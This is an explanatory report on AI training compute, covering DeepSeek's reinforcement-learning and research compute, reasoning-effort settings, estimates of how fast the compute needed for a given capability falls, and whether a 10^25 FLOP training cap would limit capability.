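In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program or another model scores each one. DeepSeek's method then compares each score r_i with the average for the group:

advantage_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the two correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the compute it used on that problem.

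Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so reinforcement learning takes 8 per token, a third more than pre-training. The difference in chip time is much larger, because a model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. A few very long answers can also delay a whole batch.

DeepSeek's first reasoning models show how small this stage was at the start of 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that used only reinforcement learning, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, plus 5,000 chip-hours to make its fine-tuning data. Both models started from V3's base model, whose pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code. According to DeepSeek, the base model could already produce plausible solutions,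 so reinforcement learning only had to pick out and strengthen the good ones.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pre-training cost. The table compares all three models with V3's 2.664 million pre-training chip-hours, assuming that V3.2's figure refers to the same run.

| Model | Released | Post-training chip-hours | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
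| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | January 2025 | about 147,000 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 266,000 | more than 10% |

DeepSeek credits the larger budget with bringing V3.2 level with GPT-5 on reasoning tests. It also admits that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs". Post-training seems to have improved V3.2's reasoning without making up for the facts it would have learned from a larger pre-training run.

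The later reports describe post-training at length but don't give its total compute. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the pipeline largely followed V3.2's, except that distillation from specialist models replaced the last round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different fields and for different levels of reasoning effort. V4 also scores its own answers to problems that a program can't check, and it reasons about each answer first, so scoring uses tokens too.

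For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning several times, merged the resulting models and started the next round from the merged model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows coding scores still rising with more steps. The number of isolated test environments running at once grew from hundreds of thousands for V4 to millions for V4.1. These counts, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3, don't convert into FLOP.

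### How much post-training would carry each model over the line

Each model's headroom is the difference between 10^25 FLOP and its 6ND estimate. The last column gives the number of tokens the model would have to generate and then train on, at 8N FLOP per token, to use up that headroom.

| Model | Pre-training, 6ND (10^24 FLOP) | Headroom (10^24 FLOP) | Headroom as a share of pre-training | Tokens to use it up (trillion) |
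|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 516% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 | 7.5 | 301% | 72 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 236% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 204% | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 | 5.7 | 131% | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 71% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.8 |

To reach 10^25 FLOP, V3's post-training would have had to use twice as many FLOP as its pre-training. At a tenth of the H800's 16-bit peak, a reasonable speed for reinforcement learning, that would have taken DeepSeek's 2,048 chips more than a year. R1 is also well below the threshold. Even at V3's full training speed, its 147,000 chip-hours come to 2×10^23 FLOP, which brings the total for V3 and R1 to about 4.1×10^24.

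V4-Pro's headroom is about 0.8 trillion tokens. At an average of 30,000 tokens per answer, reinforcement learning would use that up in about 25 million answers, spread over more than ten specialists and the final model. That isn't many for a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of test environments at once.

A post-training budget like V3.2's may or may not be enough to take V4-Pro over 10^25 FLOP, because the budget is given as a share of pre-training cost, not of FLOP. The research group Epoch AI has published assumptions that can be used to convert between them. It assumes that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent in the main text of its article but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, post-training that costs 10 per cent as much as pre-training adds 5 per cent to the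 FLOP using the main text's figures and about 2 per cent using the appendix's. V4-Pro's headroom is 3 per cent before counting attention, so only the main text's figures would take it over. The difference matters less because attention had probably taken V4-Pro past 10^25 FLOP before post-training began.

Before the main run, DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash's vision encoder on about 47 billion pairs of images and captions. It then attached the encoder to a small language model, trained it on another 236 billion tokens, and discarded the small model. Going by the encoder's published dimensions, this training took roughly 3×10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the main run.

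A per-model compute count includes post-training if it is cumulative, as the EU's is, but not if it stops at pre-training. The Commission's exemption for training reward models would lower V4's count only slightly, because V4 acts as its own reward model for the problems that need one. Post-training compute is harder to check than pre-training compute because few developers publish how many tokens their models generated during reinforcement learning. The lack of this figure made almost no difference for V3, but an inspector would need the developer's own logs to check the count for 2026 models.

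### The research behind a final run

V3's published total leaves out earlier research, but DeepSeek describes some of it in the same report. The trials of 8-bit arithmetic, multi-token prediction and expert balancing each included a pair of models about the size of V2. If those models used V2's 21 billion active parameters, the six runs took about 5×10^23 FLOP, a sixth of what V3 took. This estimate covers only the larger comparisons that DeepSeek published. DeepSeek also ran smaller versions, and it tested R1's methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before using them on V3.

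The best evidence on how much research usually costs comes from company accounts. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of the models the two companies released, and added an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI.

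The accounts don't list the cost of the final training runs, so Denain and Wu converted estimates of each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They used the ranges of utilisation given above and drew 50,000 random combinations of inputs to see how much the result could vary. Because a company pays for a model's compute some months before releasing the model, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later.

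| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Spent on other R&D per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research. These percentages are uncertain. The estimated cost of the same pre-training run varies almost fivefold across the assumed ranges, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without Hailuo in the final runs, the share falls to 12.2 per cent (90 per cent interval 6.4 to 23.5), which is if anything too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed figure leaves out hardware that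 it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3 per cent.

Even so, final runs are a minority of the spending in all three cases, and only a large error would change that. V3 ran at 35 per cent or more of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is at or above the top of the assumed range. If MiniMax and Z.ai trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, their final runs cost less than Denain and Wu estimate, and research took a larger share of the spending.

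These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail, engineers stop to find faults, and machines sit idle between runs. Research therefore accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

DeepSeek hasn't published comparable accounts, but the three companies' shares can be used to estimate the research compute behind V3. V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. If that was between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of the compute DeepSeek paid for in developing the model, the whole project took between 12 and 29 million chip-hours. Even at the low end, and assuming the experiments ran at half V3's speed, the total comes to about 1.05×10^25 FLOP.

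Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, written soon after V3's release by a member of the team behind the open OLMo models, contains a similar guess, that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. Adding V3's own run gives a total of roughly 1.0 to 1.6×10^25 FLOP. He reasons that laboratories test ideas in thousands of small runs, usually with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, so that they rarely waste a large run. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for a single release, Tülu 3, but a count of that model's post-training compute would include only one of them. He also cites estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which is far more than the 2,048 H800s in V3's cluster and ample for research on this scale.

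So a model with a final count of 3.3×10^24 FLOP may have needed over 10^25 FLOP in total. Anyone with the finished recipe, the data and the engineers could train V3 again for about the lower figure, but that figure excludes the research that produced the recipe. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is still valid because Llama's total also excludes research, but the elevenfold ratio applies only to the final runs. The ratio between the two companies' total compute could be larger or smaller.

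A developer that follows others might be able to skip much of this research. For instance, once OpenAI had shown that models could be trained to reason at length, other companies knew the idea was worth pursuing. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. If the prediction is right, the low FLOP counts of models like V3 are partly due to research by other companies, which may have used far more than 10^25 FLOP on it.

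Counting compute per model misses nearly all of the compute spent outside the main training run. The EU's rules exempt exploratory research, and each of DeepSeek's published trials used a small fraction of 10^25 FLOP. Only a company-wide total over a period would include these trials, and it would also have to cover thousands of jobs that no one outside the company has a reason to record.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agents

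A finished model can do better if it uses more compute on each question. V4.1-Flash has an explicit setting for this, a number b from 1 to 100 that users can set to ask for more or less reasoning. DeepSeek built it in during reinforcement learning by deducting a penalty from the score of each answer:

penalty = k(b) · ℓ / L, where k(b) = k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and τ controls how quickly the penalty shrinks as b rises. DeepSeek also caps the total deduction. Below the cap, another token is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than k(b)/L. If the benefit of each further token falls exponentially, as DeepSeek assumes, the best length rises linearly with b, which makes the setting predictable.

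Raising the setting from 25 to 100, with no change to the model, increased V4.1-Flash's accuracy on the Apex mathematics problems from 25.3 to 65.6 per cent. The average answer grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, compute per answer rose from about 0.9×10^15 to 2.8×10^15 FLOP. The compute used to pre-train V4.1-Flash would be enough to answer about 1.6 billion such questions at the highest setting.

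Apex shows an unusually large gain. The average across eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1 to 76.3, while GPQA-Diamond gained only 1.3 points. DeepSeek found that settings between 60 and 80 give most of the benefit for less than half the tokens. On long software tasks, accuracy didn't reliably improve with each increase in tokens, and in most of DeepSeek's tests it levelled off or dipped at some middle setting. But the highest setting matters for comparisons with closed models. V4.1-Flash's score on DeepSWE falls from 74.2, just ahead of Claude Opus 5, to 66.0 at a setting of 25.

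Extra reasoning can also stand in for training compute. V4-Flash at maximum effort beats V4-Pro at the next level down on all six mathematics and programming-contest tests in DeepSeek's table, although V4-Pro took almost four times as much compute to pre-train. Some of the margins are tiny, and V4-Pro leads on all six when both models use maximum effort. Longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA-Verified, V4-Flash scores 34.1 at maximum effort, while V4-Pro scores 45.0 with no reasoning.

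Training a model with less compute can also mean using more compute to run it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that its model usually needs more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce an answer of the same quality, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

Another way to spend compute is to let the model try several times and keep the best attempt. With its setting at 25, V4.1-Flash would succeed on Apex 58 per cent of the time in three tries if the tries were independent and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. Those three tries would use about as many tokens as one try at 100, which succeeds 65.6 per cent of the time. Real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so the true figure for three tries would be lower. Repeated attempts work best when answers can be checked reliably, as in formal mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a proof. On the 2025 Putnam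 competition, DeepSeek's V4 scored 120 out of 120 after writing candidate solutions in ordinary language, discarding those it found faulty, and turning the rest into formal proofs.

Several copies of a model can also work together. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to lead a team of agents that share one set of files and send each other messages, then compared the team with a single agent under the same time limits. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, the team succeeded in 13.6 per cent of runs after one hour and 30.0 per cent after eight, compared with 12.8 and 20.4 per cent for the single agent. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and it compared the best team set-up it had found with the best single-agent one. The team can also use more compute in the same time because several agents can generate tokens at once, so part of its gain comes from using more chips.

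A count per model includes none of this. V4.1-Flash would have to generate 135 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was pre-trained on, for its use to take as much compute as its pre-training, and even then its training total would stay the same. Under the EU's rules, the compute V4.1-Flash uses to write 86,000 tokens solving a problem counts towards its total if it does so during reinforcement learning, but not if it does so for a customer.

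## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute and did better on most tests. This comparison doesn't show how quickly compute requirements fall, because the two models differed in their developers' methods as well as their release dates. Several research groups have used data on many models to estimate the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. Their central estimates range from about 2.5 to about 60.

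### How the studies work

Each study needs every model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to get a rate from these data. One is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. If the least compute that reaches the score falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in a year, the rate is a factor of 10 per year. The other is to use all the models at once to fit an equation that links compute, date and ability.

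A trend line for a single score is often fitted to only a handful of models, so one outlier can change the slope a lot. Fitting an equation that relates compute, date and ability uses more of the data, but it gives a wrong answer if the three aren't related as the researchers assumed. Both methods are less reliable because developers of the best closed models seldom publish their training compute.

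### Estimates for pre-training and for overall ability

The figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured ability by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They then added the year, Y, to the Chinchilla formula for loss:

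L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Each year, better methods shrink the two error terms as much as if the model had e^(a/α) times as many parameters and e^(b/β) times as much training text. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the product of these two factors is the yearly rate at which the compute needed falls. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

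This is now a historical estimate because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they exclude developers' later gains from reinforcement learning. The equation also treats all developers as equally skilled at any date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

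Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more broadly. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k · ln F + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that had the same training recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

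That average passes a rough check. The best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.25 for growth in compute. With k at 0.168, this implies that developers used 4.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth for the largest models at about 5 times a year.

However, the three families give different rates. The k from Llama 2 gives 4, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20. If extra compute helps less, as it seems to in the Llama 3.1 family, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues trusted Llama 3.1 less but found no reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most able models, the rate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

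### The estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper fits a trend line to the compute needed to reach each of several fixed scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, using models from 2023 to 2025 and Epoch AI's compute estimates. Each line includes only models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average of the slopes is a 57-fold fall, which MIRI rounds to 60.

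The slopes differ enormously. The tables in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* give these results, among others:

| Index score to reach | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | 210 times |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5 times |
| 45 | 6 | 29,985 times |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 times |

The author chose the weights for the average by judgement. Leaving out the score of 45 and keeping the other weights would reduce the average from 57 to about 25, so the median is the safer summary. For the following year, the author expected 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

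MIRI's compute figures mostly leave out post-training. The author assumed that post-training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training for nearly all the models, which was probably true of most models before 2025. Post-training has grown since then, so the figures understate newer models' compute by more, which makes the compute needed seem to fall faster than it did. The study also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, but the training total doesn't include the compute used to generate those long answers.

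### Revisions in 2026

Newer work hasn't narrowed the range much. In Epoch AI's article, Anson Ho, first author on both earlier papers, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier estimates and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This figure is only partly about training, because Tadepalli is mainly interested in the compute needed to run AI systems and gives half the weight to a study of falling prices for using open models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still gives a range of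 3 to 60 and warns that a compute threshold would have to fall accordingly.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest new dataset, the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models that don't reason at length. It separates the progress all developers shared from the advantages of particular developers. Between the first period studied, centred on spring 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, an average of 3.5 times a year over about 1.6 years. In the paper's regression, the whole gain came between the first period and the middle one. Shared progress may have stalled in 2024, or developers may have begun to keep more of their improvements to themselves. The data are also noisy enough to hide a moderate gain between the middle period and the last.

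### Why catching up may be faster than leading

MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better methods if their compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the earlier model and the one that matches it with less compute both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with it.

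A developer that is catching up has the advantage of knowing that the ability is achievable, and it may know roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also train on the leader's outputs, or on those of its own larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its parent model's ability with 3 per cent of the parent's training compute. That is a thirtyfold reduction, not counting the parent's own training, but distillation alone wouldn't have produced a model better than the parent.

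Evidence from Mertens and colleagues fits this distinction. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for modest scores, but the best scores rose mainly because developers used more compute. They estimate that compute accounted for 77 per cent of the leading model's performance in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. The 88 per cent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose training compute is an outsider's guess, but compute remained the main cause when they excluded models whose compute was guessed.

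Progress at the frontier needn't always be slower. If extra compute brings diminishing gains there, even a modest improvement in methods could match the effect of a very large increase in compute, though nobody has measured this well.

Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because the compute spent on the parent model doesn't appear in the distilled model's total. MIRI kept them because, in practice, developers can usually learn from existing models. MIRI's choice suits the question of how soon others can match a large model that already exists, but is much less suited to a world where a cap has prevented anyone from training one.

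### What selecting the most efficient models does

MIRI's lines use only the model with the least compute at each point, so errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out. An estimate ten times too low can set a record, while one ten times too high usually has no effect. Early versions of the analysis gave rates as high as 200× per year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. The author corrected these, but smaller errors of the same kind are hard to find.

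Selection can also create an apparent trend where there is none. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from one developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got the same score with 41 times less compute than those at the 10th. Suppose that the compute used to reach a given score varies this much, in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that methods never improve. If two models have reached the score at the start of the period and twenty have by the end, the most efficient of the twenty will typically have used six to seven times less compute than the more efficient of the first two. The compute needed would seem to have fallen only because developers had released more models.

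Their own data show the effect of selection. The least compute used to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. From January 2023, when a model first passed that score, to March 2025, when the data end, those declines average about 6-fold and 63-fold a year. That range covers nearly the whole gap between the Rosetta Stone estimate and MIRI's higher one.

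Even the 50-fold fall needs to be read with care, because the compute figure for its endpoint, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, leaves out most of the compute behind the model's abilities. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The figure, about 2.5×10^21 FLOP, is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens.

A trend line can also mislead if its first model used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3, the first model in MIRI's data to reach a score of 45, used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. Methods almost certainly didn't improve that much in a week. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving MIRI's result. When MIRI's author reran the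 analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers have tuned newer models more closely to benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

### A fiftyfold fall

Suppose a developer first reaches some ability with 5×10^26 FLOP. This is a plausible size for a leading model, since the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The compute needed must fall fiftyfold before anyone can reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP. At a yearly rate r, that takes

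t = ln 50 / ln r years

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Years for a fiftyfold fall | Years across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 to 9.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 6.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.2 | 1.0 to never |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 5.6 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.4 | not given |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | just under 1 | not given |

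The highest rate in the table is 24 times the lowest, but the waiting times differ by a factor of only about four and a half. Rounding matters a little at the slow end, where the 2024 study's unrounded rate of 2.7 gives 4.0 years instead of 3.6. "Never" corresponds to a rate of 1, the bottom of the Rosetta Stone range, at which methods don't improve.

All these figures assume that the rate is constant and that it applies between 10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP, where few models have known compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) infer from small experiments that most past progress came from two changes that save more compute in larger runs. If they are right, the wait would be longer, because developers who stayed at 10^25 FLOP would gain less from such changes than developers who kept scaling up.

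### Checking the rates against particular models

V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. Over five months, a rate of 3 times a year gives a saving of 1.6 times, a rate of 6 gives 2.1, a rate of 16 gives 3.2 and a rate of 60 gives 5.5. These are all well below the elevenfold gap between the two models. An elevenfold saving would take seven months at 60 times a year and more than two years at 3 times a year.

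DeepSeek released V2, which already had a sparse design, two months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Much of the gap between V3 and Llama therefore reflects Meta's choice of design, not progress in the five months between them, so the gap does not show that the true rate is above 60. Comparing models from a single developer avoids some of this problem.

| Earlier and later model | Months apart | Fall in compute | Equivalent yearly rate |
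|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 11 times | more than 300 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 | about 10 times | about 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, base models | about 5 | 2.3 times | about 7 |
| Kimi K2 and K3, by Moonshot's claim | 12 | 2.5 times | 2.5 |

MIRI uses the Qwen pair to check its own estimate. The finished Qwen3 model beats the older one partly by reasoning at length, but the two base models are also very close in performance, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole reduction in compute. The rate for the DeepSeek pair is slightly too high because V4.1-Flash's base model doesn't quite match V4-Pro's. Moonshot's figure is for loss, not test scores, and is most comparable to the 2024 estimate, which it nearly matches.

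In both fast pairs, the earlier model is dense and the later one is a mixture of experts, while all four models in the slower pairs are already sparse. A developer can make that switch only once. If many developers made it between 2023 and 2025, MIRI's data would show a burst of compute savings that can't continue at the same pace. Four pairs are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to doubt that a rate of 60 would last several years.

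Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which does much better on MMLU with about the same training compute. From this improvement, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

The eight-month lag that CAISI found between V4-Pro and GPT-5 could provide another test of the rate if OpenAI published GPT-5's training compute. The lag would imply about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and about 1.5×10^26 if it falls 60-fold. Either figure is possible for a leading model of 2025.

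DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP. MIRI's author predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80 per cent interval from a tenth to ten times that amount. Shah expected about 3×10^23. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, which makes the forecast harder to settle. On a later version of the index, V4-Flash outscored V3.2 by five points with about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a third less than the estimate for V3.2-Exp. That is only an upper limit on the compute needed to match V3.2, because DeepSeek used most of its efficiency gains to make a better model. A smaller developer may have matched V3.2 with far less.

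## What a 10^25 FLOP cap would and would not hold back

Two detailed proposals would legally cap training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP and the other at 10^27, so a cap at 10^25 is hypothetical. It would permit most of the strong models whose developers publish their specifications, and forbid any model that the closed companies train with more compute than that.

The stricter proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead it. Developers could keep using existing larger models, but could add only 10^23 FLOP of post-training to them. The figures are a starting point for negotiation. Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the compute of near-frontier models such as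 DeepSeek-V3, although V3 used more than three times as much.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a looser cap in *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human. He would set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model output, which was more than any system had used when he wrote in 2025. He would also limit how fast a model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second.

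| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| MIRI's draft treaty, post-training of existing models | 10^23 | Forbidden |
| MIRI's draft treaty, new training | 10^24 | Forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The provider has extra duties |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | The developer must report the run |
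| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Forbidden |

Other plans share the aim. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, as more centralised than his own plan, because it would send all frontier development through one international body. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

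An argument for a cap at 10^25 FLOP needs five claims:

1. A limit on training compute limits what a model can do.
2. The limit keeps working for long enough to be worth its cost.
3. The models that remain legal are useful.
4. Those models are safe, or are tools that do bounded tasks under human direction.
5. Governments can find and stop runs that break the rule.

### Compute as a bound on capability

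A training run of up to 10^25 FLOP can produce a far more capable model now than it could in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched the best ordinary chat models of that year, and V4-Flash is clearly better with a quarter less compute. V4-Pro, which used about 10^25 FLOP, scored 90 on GPQA-Diamond in US government tests, while none of the models in DeepSeek's 2024 comparison exceeded 65, however much compute they had used. Some of that rise comes from long reasoning, which a training cap wouldn't limit because it uses compute after training.

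*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly uses V3 to argue that record amounts of pre-training compute are still enough to reach the frontier but are less necessary than they were. An essay from Cohere (2024) had already called the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing. Cohere has an interest in the matter because it develops models, but the models released since then support its claim.

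Defenders of compute limits can reply that, at any one date, compute still predicts which models are more capable. V4-Pro beats V4-Flash, which had the same developer and similar methods but a quarter of the compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* claims only that compute tracks capability "reasonably well", and better if the law also restricts research. This is a good defence of a threshold like the EU's, because a regulator looking for this year's most advanced models only has to rank them. It is a weaker defence of a cap, which is supposed to keep some level of ability out of reach. For that, the ability achievable with 10^25 FLOP would have to stay the same from one year to the next.

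*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early plan for a moratorium enforced through compute, concedes that the plan depends on compute remaining a strong proxy for how advanced a model is. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements between August and October 2024, before V3 appeared. The experts generally agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes, but they were already divided over what role training compute should play.

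The first claim holds only in the sense that a cap causes delay. If a leading model takes fifty times as much compute as the cap allows, the delay is one to four years on the central estimates of progress.

### How long the delay would last

Those estimates all come from years when somebody was training with more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 4 models learned from a teacher model that almost certainly exceeded that threshold, and Chinese developers may have learned a good deal from Claude. OpenAI showed other developers that training models to reason at length was worthwhile. A worldwide cap would prevent new teacher models of that size and new demonstrations of what large runs can do. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains came from changes that save more compute in larger runs, which also suggests slower progress for developers who can't scale up.

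However, a cap wouldn't remove existing models or published methods. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them with open weights, and these could continue to generate training data for smaller models. Models below the cap would most likely keep improving quickly until they caught up with the best pre-cap models, then slow down. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how distillation works, because a student model needs far less compute to approach its teacher than to surpass it.

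How much they slowed would depend on how much compute it takes to discover better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper took. Nine needed almost none. Some of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of 10^25.

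Barnett then asked how many of the methods could have been developed under a cap. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s.

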